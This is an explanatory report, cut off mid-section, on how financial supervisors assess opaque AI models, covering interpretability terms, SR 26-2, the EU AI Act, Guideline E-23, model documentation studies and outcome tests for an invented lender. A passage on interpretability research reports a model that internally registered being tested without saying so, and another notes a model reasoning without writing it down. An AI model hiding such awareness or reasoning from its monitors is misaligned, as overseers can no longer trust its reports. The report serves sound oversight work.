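# How supervisors and firms can assess AI systems without full interpretability

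## Why supervisors cannot rely on looking inside the model

A supervisor is a public authority that monitors whether firms manage their risks and obey the rules. Banks, insurers and airlines have supervisors, and governments are now working out how to supervise AI developers. The staff who inspect firms for a supervisor are called examiners. In a bank, much of what they inspect is models. A model is a program that turns data about a customer or a market into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and people then act on that estimate. Many newer models come from machine learning, in which a computer fits the model to past data and no person writes its rules. Such a model can work well for years even though no one, including its builders, can fully explain how it gets from input to output.

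The supervisor must still decide whether the system is fit for its purpose. That depends on the purpose as much as the system, since a model that ranks credit-card customers accurately may be useless for small businesses. The supervisor must also know which named person is responsible for the system and has the authority to change it or switch it off. Finally, it must judge whether anyone would notice if the system began to do harm, and how soon they could stop it. A complete view of the model's inner workings would help a great deal in judging fitness, somewhat in detecting harm, and hardly at all in establishing who is responsible.

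The example lender is an invented firm whose staff built a machine-learning credit model that scores loan applications. The lender also runs an agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools. The agent reads a customer's complaint about a card payment, looks up the transaction, and grants or refuses a refund. It settles 20,000 such disputes a month and runs on a language model that the lender bought from another company. The organisation that develops an AI system is usually called its provider, and the organisation that uses it is called its deployer. The lender is both provider and deployer of the credit model but only the deployer of the language model, which will limit what it can show an examiner.

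### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

People who discuss opaque models, including official bodies, use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely. In September 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges that explainability has no agreed definition, then defines both terms for regulatory use. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain the model's output to a person, such as why it recommended refusing an applicant. On these definitions every interpretable model is explainable, but not the reverse. Where nobody can follow the workings, a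 firm can still describe how the model behaves, or produce a post hoc explanation, which a separate method generates afterward without opening up the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out in a footnote. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why, and what the decision means to the user. The US banking agencies have defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which is close to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. With such different definitions in use, if an examiner asks the example lender to demonstrate the "explainability" of its credit model, the lender might send a list of the factors that counted most against each refused applicant, when the examiner wanted an account of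 the computation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' usage seems more useful for supervision because it separates what a firm can nearly always supply in some form from what it often cannot supply at all.

Transparency is how much of a system an outsider can see, including its code, training data, suppliers and model parameters. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat it as a precondition for any supervisory assessment, and note that it depends on whether a firm built the model itself, took an open-source one or licensed a proprietary one from a vendor. A system can be transparent without being interpretable, or interpretable without being transparent. A developer can publish every parameter of a language model without anyone understanding why it writes what it writes, while a vendor can refuse to disclose a ten-line scorecard that any clerk could follow. Legislators can address the vendor's secrecy by giving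 supervisors a right of access, but access won't make the language model interpretable.

Each of these properties is a matter of degree. A supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer, in the words of the Institute's paper, "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough will depend on how the model is used.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

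A decision tree is the standard example of a readable model. It consists of questions with branches. Does the applicant spend more than 40% of income on debt? If so, has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If so, refuse. Anyone can trace a case from the top to the bottom, see which answer settled it, and say what would have happened had the answer been different. Generalised additive models are nearly as easy. They compute a score of the form

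score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in current job) + …

where b is a constant and each f is a curve that the lender can plot on a page. Because the contributions simply add up, an examiner can read off what income did for a given applicant without knowing anything else about that applicant.

Deep neural networks do not allow this. A network passes the same inputs through a series of layers, each of which computes h′ = σ(Wh + b), where h is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights set by training, and σ is a nonlinear function. The result becomes the input to the next layer. The lender could print every weight, but because the layers are nonlinear, the effect of income on the score depends on all the other inputs at once, through thousands of weights that mean nothing individually. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular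 combinations of inputs. They add that these networks often have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, so the data alone does not determine the parameters.

Language models make the problem worse. They are far larger, and even GPT-3, an older model, had 175 billion parameters. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each one at random from the likeliest candidates. The same input can therefore give different outputs on different runs (non-determinism), so the example lender's agent might grant a refund on one run and refuse it on another for the same complaint. The deployer usually does not know what text the provider trained the model on. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that even when the provider has published the weights, it is still hard to predict the model's behaviour or establish what it can and cannot do.

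People can also take in only about seven rules or nodes, according to an estimate by Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens cited in the Institute's paper. A decision tree with four hundred branches is interpretable in principle, but no examiner will hold it all in mind. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends partly on who is reading it, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues admit that supervisors may struggle even with models that count as interpretable.

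Supervisors could insist on a decision tree for the credit model, though how much accuracy this would lose is disputed. Complex models often predict better, but the Canadian banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have argued that they do not always do so. Supervisors could not insist on one for the dispute agent, because nobody has a decision tree that can read a rambling letter about a hotel booking and work out what the customer wants.

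### How far interpretability research had come by December 2026

Most of this difficulty would disappear if researchers could read a network the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. A team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out to do roughly that. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were working better, and Anthropic was using monitors based on them in production, but the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith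 and colleagues, had described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Translation tools come nearest to what a supervisor might want. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some point, into a passage of English. The other learns to turn the English back into the numbers. The researchers train the pair together until the rebuilt numbers match the originals, reasoning that a description must capture something of the state if the state can be recovered from it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model represented that it was undergoing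 a test and did not mention this in its output. The team corroborated this finding by independent methods. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the training rewards the English only for being good enough to rebuild the numbers, not for being faithful. The method also needs the model's activations, which a firm cannot see if, like the example lender, it reaches a bought model only through the vendor's service.

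Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including some that attribute an output to features of the input, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time appeared to detect brain regions responding to human emotion, which showed that it could find patterns where there were none. An examiner given an explanation from one of these methods might reasonably ask what the same method produces on an untrained copy of the model.

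Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that the individual neurons of large models (the units that each compute one of those bent sums) are mostly legible. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Even if they hold up, knowing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain why the neurons together produced the decision to refuse Mrs Smith's refund.

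The inside of a model is not yet readable enough for supervisors to rely on, but outsiders can still read its outputs and written reasoning. In the update, Lindsey also fears that reading these will catch fewer problems as models improve, because more of their thinking happens without being written down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

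### The rules on models, from 2001 to 2026

Bank supervisors were concerned about black-box models long before deep learning. In January 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, was proposing to let banks use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they needed. In a passage quoted by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the Committee objected to "a 'black box' that is not well understood by bank personnel" because it gives no confidence in the ratings or the estimates of default. The Committee wanted the bank's own staff to understand the model. In later reforms it also barred the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk and set floors under the results, which limits the damage a bad model can do whether or not anyone understands it.

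In the United States, the main text for fifteen years was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk management that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued jointly in April 2011. Model risk management is a firm's rules for building, checking, approving, monitoring and retiring its models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. The agencies wanted the business staff who used a model to be able to question its assumptions when the results looked odd. They accepted that, for a model bought from a vendor, a bank might have to rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with others. In 2021 the OCC added a handbook for its examiners that addressed AI and explainability directly.

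Under guidance of this kind, in the US and elsewhere, firms must rate each model by its riskiness and apply the rules more often and more intensively to riskier models. Complexity raises the rating, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority lists lack of explainability as one source of complexity. A high rating then brings heavier demands to document the model's logic, show that its design is conceptually sound and make it understandable to the people who rely on it, which are the demands an opaque model is least able to meet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that "somewhat ironically" the guidelines make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

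A risk-based regime should apply more scrutiny where less is known, so the principle is not obviously at fault. If there is a fault, it lies in the kind of evidence supervisors then ask for. A firm that cannot explain how its model works may still be able to prove a great deal about how the model performs and how staff control it. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Applied literally, that would rule out every bought language model, including the example lender's.

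The US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined them. Much of the old approach remains. The agencies still treat more complex models as riskier, and firms still need effective challenge, which is critical review of a model by people with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. Firms also still need to validate the models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. The agencies are more flexible about opaque designs, and accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may work better where checking the model's theory is impractical. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that failing to follow it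 will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The largest change is in a footnote. The agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving", but they confirm that its principles apply to other AI models. SR 26-2 therefore covers the example lender's credit model but not its dispute agent, which is more opaque and is the one that moves money. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies write that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that such tools remain under the general expectations for risk management, which are much less specific. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the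 bulletin that carried the guidance, the 2021 handbook was withdrawn along with the 2011 text. The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, and in November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use rather than the type of model. It applies beyond finance and beyond Europe. Cooley's law-firm summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, lists providers, deployers, importers and distributors among those the Act binds, wherever they are, if they bring AI to the EU market. The Act bans some practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and AI built into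 regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates when it amended the Act in July 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Credit scoring belongs to the stand-alone group, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* notes, so the example lender's credit model would fall under the duties if the lender did business in the EU. But the Act exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that began using its credit model in November 2027 and didn't change the design could keep it outside those duties indefinitely.

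## What the documentation must show and how it is checked

An examiner who cannot interpret a model usually starts with the firm's documentation, which covers what the model is for, what data went into it, how it performed in tests and who is responsible for it. Good documentation also includes evidence for each claim. The claims may still be false, so much of the examiner's work is choosing some of them and trying to confirm them.

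*Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to write a technical file before putting the system on the market or into service, and to keep the file up to date. The file must show that the system complies with the Act, in enough detail for an authority to assess it, and *Annex IV* lists its minimum contents. In Canada, *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply to the banks and insurers it supervises from 1 May 2027. Like SR 26-2 in the United States, the guideline covers model risk management as a whole, but it includes standards for documentation and a list of facts that a firm must keep on every model.

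The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is for developers of models, such as language models, that other firms build into their own products. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, though signing is not conclusive proof. The code includes a *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes beside each field that show who may see the answer: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, or the firms that build on the model.

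### The parts of a file

The statement of purpose comes first because everything else depends on it. For the example lender's credit model, it might read "scores applications for personal loans from individuals; not for business loans, and not for deciding which late payers to pursue". An examiner can compare that with a list of the programs that call the model. If the collections department has been using the scores to decide whom to phone, the lender is using the model for something nobody approved. OSFI wants the firm's inventory of models to include their approved uses, which makes the comparison easy.

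The section on data should explain where the data came from and how staff selected, cleaned and labelled it. Labelling matters in lending because someone had to decide whether paying three months late counts as a default. The examiner should also check who is missing from the data. A lender knows whether a borrower repaid only if it made the loan, so the credit model has learned nothing directly about applicants the lender refused. Even a detailed description of 200,000 past loans is seriously incomplete if it doesn't mention those applicants.

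Firms can document their design choices even when a model is opaque. The lender's staff cannot explain how its network combines income with debt, but they can explain why they preferred a network to a decision tree, how much accuracy they gained, what they set the training process to optimise and what they gave up in return. Annex IV requires an account of all this, including the reasons for the main choices. OSFI also expects firms to document the role of expert judgement, including which experts took part and how their views affected the model's output.

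Annex IV has the most demanding requirements for test results. The provider must describe the test data and the measures used, and include the test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". It must give the degree of accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it intends the system to be used. It must also explain why its measures suit the system. This explanation matters because a lender that reported only the share of correct predictions could make a useless model look good. If 96% of borrowers repay, a model that approves everybody is right 96% of the time but identifies none of the borrowers who will default.

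Known limits are most useful when the firm pairs each one with a control. OSFI lets a firm approve a model despite identified weaknesses if it has compensating measures in place, or if those responsible justify using the model anyway. If the credit model is unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history, the lender can record this in the file and send those applications to a human underwriter. The examiner can then check both the weakness and the underwriter's review.

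The record of changes should let a reader work out which version was in use on any date and how it differed from the one before. This is harder for models that update themselves as new data arrives because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a change. In the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*, OSFI left firms to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. An examiner would do well to ask what those criteria are and when a change last met them.

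The last item to document is who is responsible for the model. OSFI requires firms to record an owner, a developer, a reviewer and an approver for any model that carries more than negligible risk. Annex IV requires only the provider's name and the signatures on the test reports, which is little information for authorities who may need to find the person who can switch the system off. But OSFI's guideline also allows the owner to be a "unit" instead of an individual, so a firm could list a department.

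| Part of the file | Annex IV | Guideline E-23 | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden uses | Intended purpose; instructions for the deployer | Approved uses; restrictions on use | Intended or prohibited uses; acceptable use policy |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Sources; how staff create, access and maintain the data | Types, broad origin and curation for all readers; selection and bias measures for authorities only |
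| Design choices | Logic, reasons, trade-offs, aim of optimisation | Assumptions, method, expert judgement | Outline of the architecture for all readers; training process and reasons for authorities only |
| Test results | Signed and dated reports; accuracy by group | Developers' tests, then an independent review | No field |
| Known limits | Limitations; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Limitations, with exceptions | No separate field |
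| Changes | Changes over the system's life, including planned ones | Version, date of deployment, last and next review | Version names; old forms kept for 10 years |
| Accountable people | Provider; signatories of test reports | Owner, developer, reviewer, approver | Provider |

All three regimes allow documentation to be proportionate to some extent. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form under Article 11, and OSFI ties the amount of documentation to the model's risk rating. The form in the EU code recommends about 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process.

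### Checking one claim

A reviewer can test a file by taking a single claim and following it down to the model. Suppose that the example lender makes this claim about its credit model: on 10,000 past loans, of which 400 ended in default, the model achieved an AUC of 0.81. AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk:

AUC = P(score of a random defaulter > score of a random non-defaulter)

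where a higher score means higher risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The claim is worth checking because the lender's committee relied on it when it approved the model, and because it is precise enough to be wrong.

The reviewer first finds the test report, which should have a date, a signature and enough detail to identify both the data and the model. A file name such as "validation_final" is not enough, because someone may have overwritten the file since the test. A hash is better. It is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. The lender's test report is dated March 2026, covers version 4.2 of the model, and gives one hash for the model and another for the data on loans from 2024.

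The reviewer then computes the hash of the model now scoring applications, and it does not match. The inventory shows that version 4.3 went live in June 2026, after the developers had regrouped the income bands and refitted the model. They classed the change as minor and nobody repeated the tests, so the lender's evidence, though sound, is about a model it no longer uses. A Canadian lender in this position would also have a problem under E-23, because OSFI expects changes to a model's algorithms or parameters to prompt a review and to be approved before they take effect.

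Finally, reviewers repeat the measurement. OSFI requires the review to be independent of development, though the reviewers may be the firm's own staff. They run version 4.2 on the archived loans and should get 0.81 again, because the credit model always gives the same output for the same input. If they get anything else, the data, the code or the reported figure is wrong. They do get 0.81, which confirms the original result. Version 4.3 scores 0.80 on the same loans, which is close enough. But on 10,000 newer loans, from the first half of 2025 and also with 400 defaults, it scores only 0.75. With 400 defaults, each figure has a standard error of about 0.014, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

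The file should help the reviewer choose between several possible explanations. The applicants may have changed. The inputs may also have changed. For example, the developers may have trained the model on incomes that staff had checked against payslips, while the live application form lets applicants state their income without proof. OSFI tells reviewers to assess how well results carry over between development data and live data, which would reveal this difference. Or the developers may have used some of the 2024 loans when they refitted the model. In that case, the model was tested partly on loans it had been fitted to, and the 0.80 overstated its performance from the start.

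A claim can pass every check in the procedure and still have little evidence behind it. The lender also claims that version 4.2 ranks applicants under 25 nearly as well as everyone else, with an AUC of 0.78. The reviewers repeat the calculation and get the same figure. But the test data include only 1,200 borrowers under 25, of whom 60 defaulted, so the true AUC could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.71 and 0.85. The lender therefore does not know whether its model works for young people.

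Because nobody can do this for every sentence in a file, a sensible reviewer would check the claims on which the approval rested, plus a few others picked at random so that the firm cannot predict which ones to prepare.

### What studies have found about published documentation

Banks do not publish their model files, so researchers have mostly studied what developers publish. The usual format is the model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, training, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019. A system card covers the same topics for a whole product, including the tools and safeguards around the model.

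*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that developers had placed on the sharing site Hugging Face by October 2022. Fewer than half, 32,111, had a model card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in, and found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. About nine in ten of those limitations sections included disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use, which protect the developer but give the user almost no information about where the model fails.

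Nearly all popular models now have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can download, as of January 2026. It found a card for 99.6% of them, safety-specific fields for 75.2%, and a policy on acceptable uses for only 21.2%. Cards had become more common, but their contents had not improved as much. Developers often warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how they had tested it, what failures they had seen or under what conditions its safeguards broke down, so nobody else could rerun the tests. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers covered these subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in a sample of 100 cards.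 Over 90% covered the architecture and the evaluation measures, while only about 20% addressed interpretability.

A field filled with placeholder text can be worse than an empty one if it leads a reader to stop looking. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Each inventory lists a model's components, data, licences and documentation in a machine-readable form. The tool also scores inventories for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. Every inventory had all the required fields, such as a serial number, but on average only 19.5% of the model-card part was complete. Practically all of them had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions had real content instead of placeholder text. A supervisor who only checked whether the field was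 filled in would have accepted nearly a hundred thousand descriptions. The tool may be partly at fault, since it could have missed descriptions that a person would have found on the page.

Large developers have more staff to write documentation, but their record is mixed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 the year before, but the index team has since rewritten its criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, so the drop may overstate or understate the real change. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher than the rest, which is mildly encouraging for banks.

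In the index, Wan and colleagues found that companies often disclosed the results of many evaluations but too little of the method for an outsider to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The example lender's reviewers could ask their colleagues whether the refit had used the test loans, but a customer of these companies cannot tell from what they publish whether a model did well on a test because it is capable or because its training data included the questions.

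The documentation of agents is poorer still. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public information on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It covered eight safety items for each agent, such as whether the developer had tested it and whether outsiders had, and found no information for 135 of the 240 items. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, developers relied at most on the documentation of the underlying model, although an agent's riskiest behaviour depends heavily on the tools, memory and permissions around the model. The index used only public information and corrections from the companies, so a paying customer may well see more.

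### Models bought from other companies

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms that responded said they only partially understood the AI they used, because they relied on other companies' models. Few of them could build their own instead, since a large language model requires more money and computing power than most financial firms have.

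Because the example lender built its dispute agent around a bought language model, the EU code would treat it as a downstream provider, a firm that builds its own AI system on someone else's model. If the model's developer had signed the code, the lender could expect to receive the parts of the Model Documentation Form meant for such firms. These cover the model's name and versions, its intended uses, the software it needs, and roughly what types of data went into it. The form also covers how the developer designed the training process and why, how it chose the data, and what it did about bias, but those answers go only to the authorities, and only when the AI Office asks for them. The form has no field for test results, although developers of the most advanced models have further documentation duties under another chapter of the code.

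The lender can ask for more. Signatories to the European Commission's code promise to supply any further information a downstream provider needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties, normally within 14 days. But the promise is subject to trade secret protection, and a developer could reasonably argue that its training data is a trade secret. A national authority can get answers that the lender cannot by going through the AI Office, but it must show that it strictly needs them to supervise under the Act. Under the code, this route is meant mainly for high-risk systems, and a card-dispute agent is probably not one.

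A contract can fill some of these gaps. The lender might require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version running while the lender tests the new one. It might also ask for the vendor's test reports, prompt news of incidents, and access for its auditors and supervisor. Without the first two terms, a model change could make the lender's own tests out of date, as the change from version 4.2 to 4.3 did, but without anyone at the lender knowing. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get any of these terms from a large developer, and no contract can make the vendor supply an explanation of the model's inner workings that the vendor does not have.

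Vendors of business software often offer certificates instead. Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building workplace agents tended to define safety in terms of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, had certificates for its Breeze agents and had commissioned an attempt to break into the system, but published neither the method nor the results. A data security certificate is useful, but it isn't evidence that an agent will do its job correctly, such as refunding the right customers.

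Supervisors disagree about how much allowance to make for the difficulty of validating models bought from vendors. The 2011 US guidance let banks adjust their validation of these models, and Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rest on the best available information. OSFI considered requests for similar concessions and refused nearly all of them. When financial firms asked what to do about vendors that will not share enough documentation, OSFI answered that each firm must make sure it gets enough. It also refused their request for a grace period to validate a vendor's update after it had gone live, though a firm may set a policy that lets it use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete. The strictest position is still that of the Emirati central bank, which demanded in November 2022 that banks fully understand any model they buy.

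The Emirati rule is a problem for large language models because even their vendors do not fully understand them. Relying on the "best available information" lets a vendor decide how much is available. OSFI's approach seems the most workable. It gives a firm a reason to press its vendor for information or find a more forthcoming one. It also expects the firm to have controls that check whether the vendor's product gives appropriate answers, which the firm can do without the vendor's help.

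A bought product may also contain another company's model. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and most of the agents' makers had no model of their own. The vendor of such an agent may know as little about the underlying model as the bank that buys it. OSFI expects a review of a bought model to cover any models that feed into it, and leaves the firm to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

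The lender does, however, know everything about its own part of the system. It wrote the instructions that the agent receives with each complaint, chose which databases the agent can read, and set the largest refund it can grant. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* proposes that firms document this whole arrangement and not only the model inside it. The company submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The proposal seems right, because the same language model could summarise research for the lender's staff or pay refunds to customers, and the vendor's documentation of it would be identical in both cases.

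### When the file is complete and the controls do not work

The main objection to relying on documentation is that a firm can document its controls very well even when they fail in practice. Certavixx Technologies writes that "compliance can succeed on paper while failing in operation". Suppose the example lender's file includes a rule that an employee must review every refund above $500 before the agent pays it. The rule has an owner, an approval date and a training manual. But the employee has 400 such refunds to review each day, has never seen the agent make an obvious mistake, and clicks "approve" after four seconds. The refunds get no real review even though the documents are all in order. More documentation could make this worse if it takes up the time of people who might otherwise have watched the reviewer.

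The usual argument for documentation is that it creates claims others can check. If a lender commits in writing to reviewing every refund above $500, an examiner can compare that rule with the system's logs and ask the employee who reviews refunds to describe the last one that looked wrong. Without a written rule, the lender could describe whatever practice was convenient after something went wrong. Dates and signatures make it harder to invent a rule afterwards, and they identify someone who must explain, for example, why a review took only four seconds.

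This reply is sound only if the firm makes specific claims, and only for subjects the firm has written about. A firm that fears being caught out has good reason to write "Appropriate human oversight is in place", which is too vague to be proved false, instead of "A person reviews every refund above $500 before payment", which can be. The risk of omitted subjects is a good argument for fixed lists of contents such as Annex IV, even though they are tedious, because a missing test report is then a finding in itself. If the firm chooses its own headings, an examiner may not notice that the report is missing.

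Certavixx Technologies suggests that firms should link each control in the file to evidence that it operated, and should reassess a system when something changes, such as the vendor's model, instead of waiting for an annual review. It also complains that none of the case studies in the Financial Stability Board's consultation report shows a control under stress. An examiner can look for such evidence by asking the lender for examples of refunds that the agent proposed and the employee refused. If the employee has refused none in a year, the examiner should find out how long the employee spent on each proposed refund.

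## Testing what the system does

Outcome testing is possible even when the tester cannot see inside a system. The tester gives the system an input, records the output, and compares it with what later happened or with what a competent person would have decided. This works on a language model as well as on a ten-line scorecard, and the example lender can test the agent it bought without the vendor's help. The weakness is that the results cover only cases already tried, while the supervisor wants to know how the system will treat customers who have not applied yet.

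### The main tests

The basic test of accuracy uses cases from after the period covered by the training data. The credit model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk, fell from 0.80 to 0.75 in such a test. A lender that sets interest rates from the predicted chance of default needs the probabilities to be accurate as well as the ranking. If the model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 200 should default. If 300 do, the lender has charged too little for the risk, even if the model ranked the borrowers well. A loan may take a year or more to go bad, so the lender can't yet tell how accurate the model is for its newest borrowers.

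Later events won't show whether the dispute agent was right, so the lender has to ask experienced staff to decide a sample of disputes without seeing the agent's answers, and then compare the answers. It should also give some disputes to two employees separately. If the employees disagree with each other on 6% of disputes, a 5% rate of disagreement with the agent is weak evidence against it.

A challenger is a second model that does the same job by another method, often a simpler one. Suppose the lender fits an additive scorecard to the same training data. The scorecard reaches an AUC of 0.77 on the 2024 loans and 0.74 on the 2025 loans, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the neural network. The network's lead has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01, so an examiner could reasonably ask why the lender uses a model nobody can interpret for so small a gain. Applicants whom one model would approve and the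 other refuse also deserve human review, since one of the two decisions must be wrong. A challenger has limits, because both models are fitted to the same loans, which leave out the applicants the lender refused.

In 2025 guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. Banks in Europe mostly do not restrict AI this much. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 banks told the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Ten used AI for credit scoring. Most kept older tools running alongside the AI models, at least at first, and thought this gave them extra assurance about explainability. The ECB did not verify the banks' accounts.

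To test sensitivity, the tester changes one input slightly and watches the output. If raising an applicant's income from $41,000 to $41,500 makes the credit model less likely to approve the loan, the lender needs to find out why. With a network, the tester has to repeat this on many different applicants, because the effect of income varies from one to the next. For the dispute agent, the tester might reword a complaint, add spelling mistakes or change the customer's name, and check that the decision stays the same. (SHAP and similar methods combine many such changes into an explanation of one decision.)

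Repeatability is easier to measure. The credit model gives the same score every time, but the agent may not. Suppose that the tester submits one complaint 20 times and the agent grants a refund 14 times. Two customers who sent that complaint would then get different answers with a probability of about

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The lender could send complaints like this to its staff. But an agent that gives the same answer 20 times out of 20 may be wrong every time.

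After release, the lender has to watch for drift, meaning changes in the applicants or in how their details relate to repayment. Lenders often measure changes in the applicants with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band i when the lender built the model and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose the high, middle and low risk bands held 20%, 30% and 50% of applicants, and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%. The index is 0.15 × ln(1.75) + 0 − 0.15 × ln(0.7), or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 is stable and anything over 0.25 is a serious change, so this result calls for a closer look. The index is available at once, without waiting for anyone to default. It can also stay at zero while the model gets worse, for instance if the same kinds of people apply but a recession makes them less able to repay.

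None of the banks in the ECB workshops let their models keep learning after release, which makes drift easier to diagnose because the cause must lie outside the model. Some had dashboards with standard measures for every model, but few had automated validation tools or an explicit fallback for when the AI failed. Detecting a failure helps little if the lender has no other system to switch to, which is another reason to keep the old scorecard working.

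### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Suppose the lender's staff check 300 disputes and find that the agent decided all of them correctly. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

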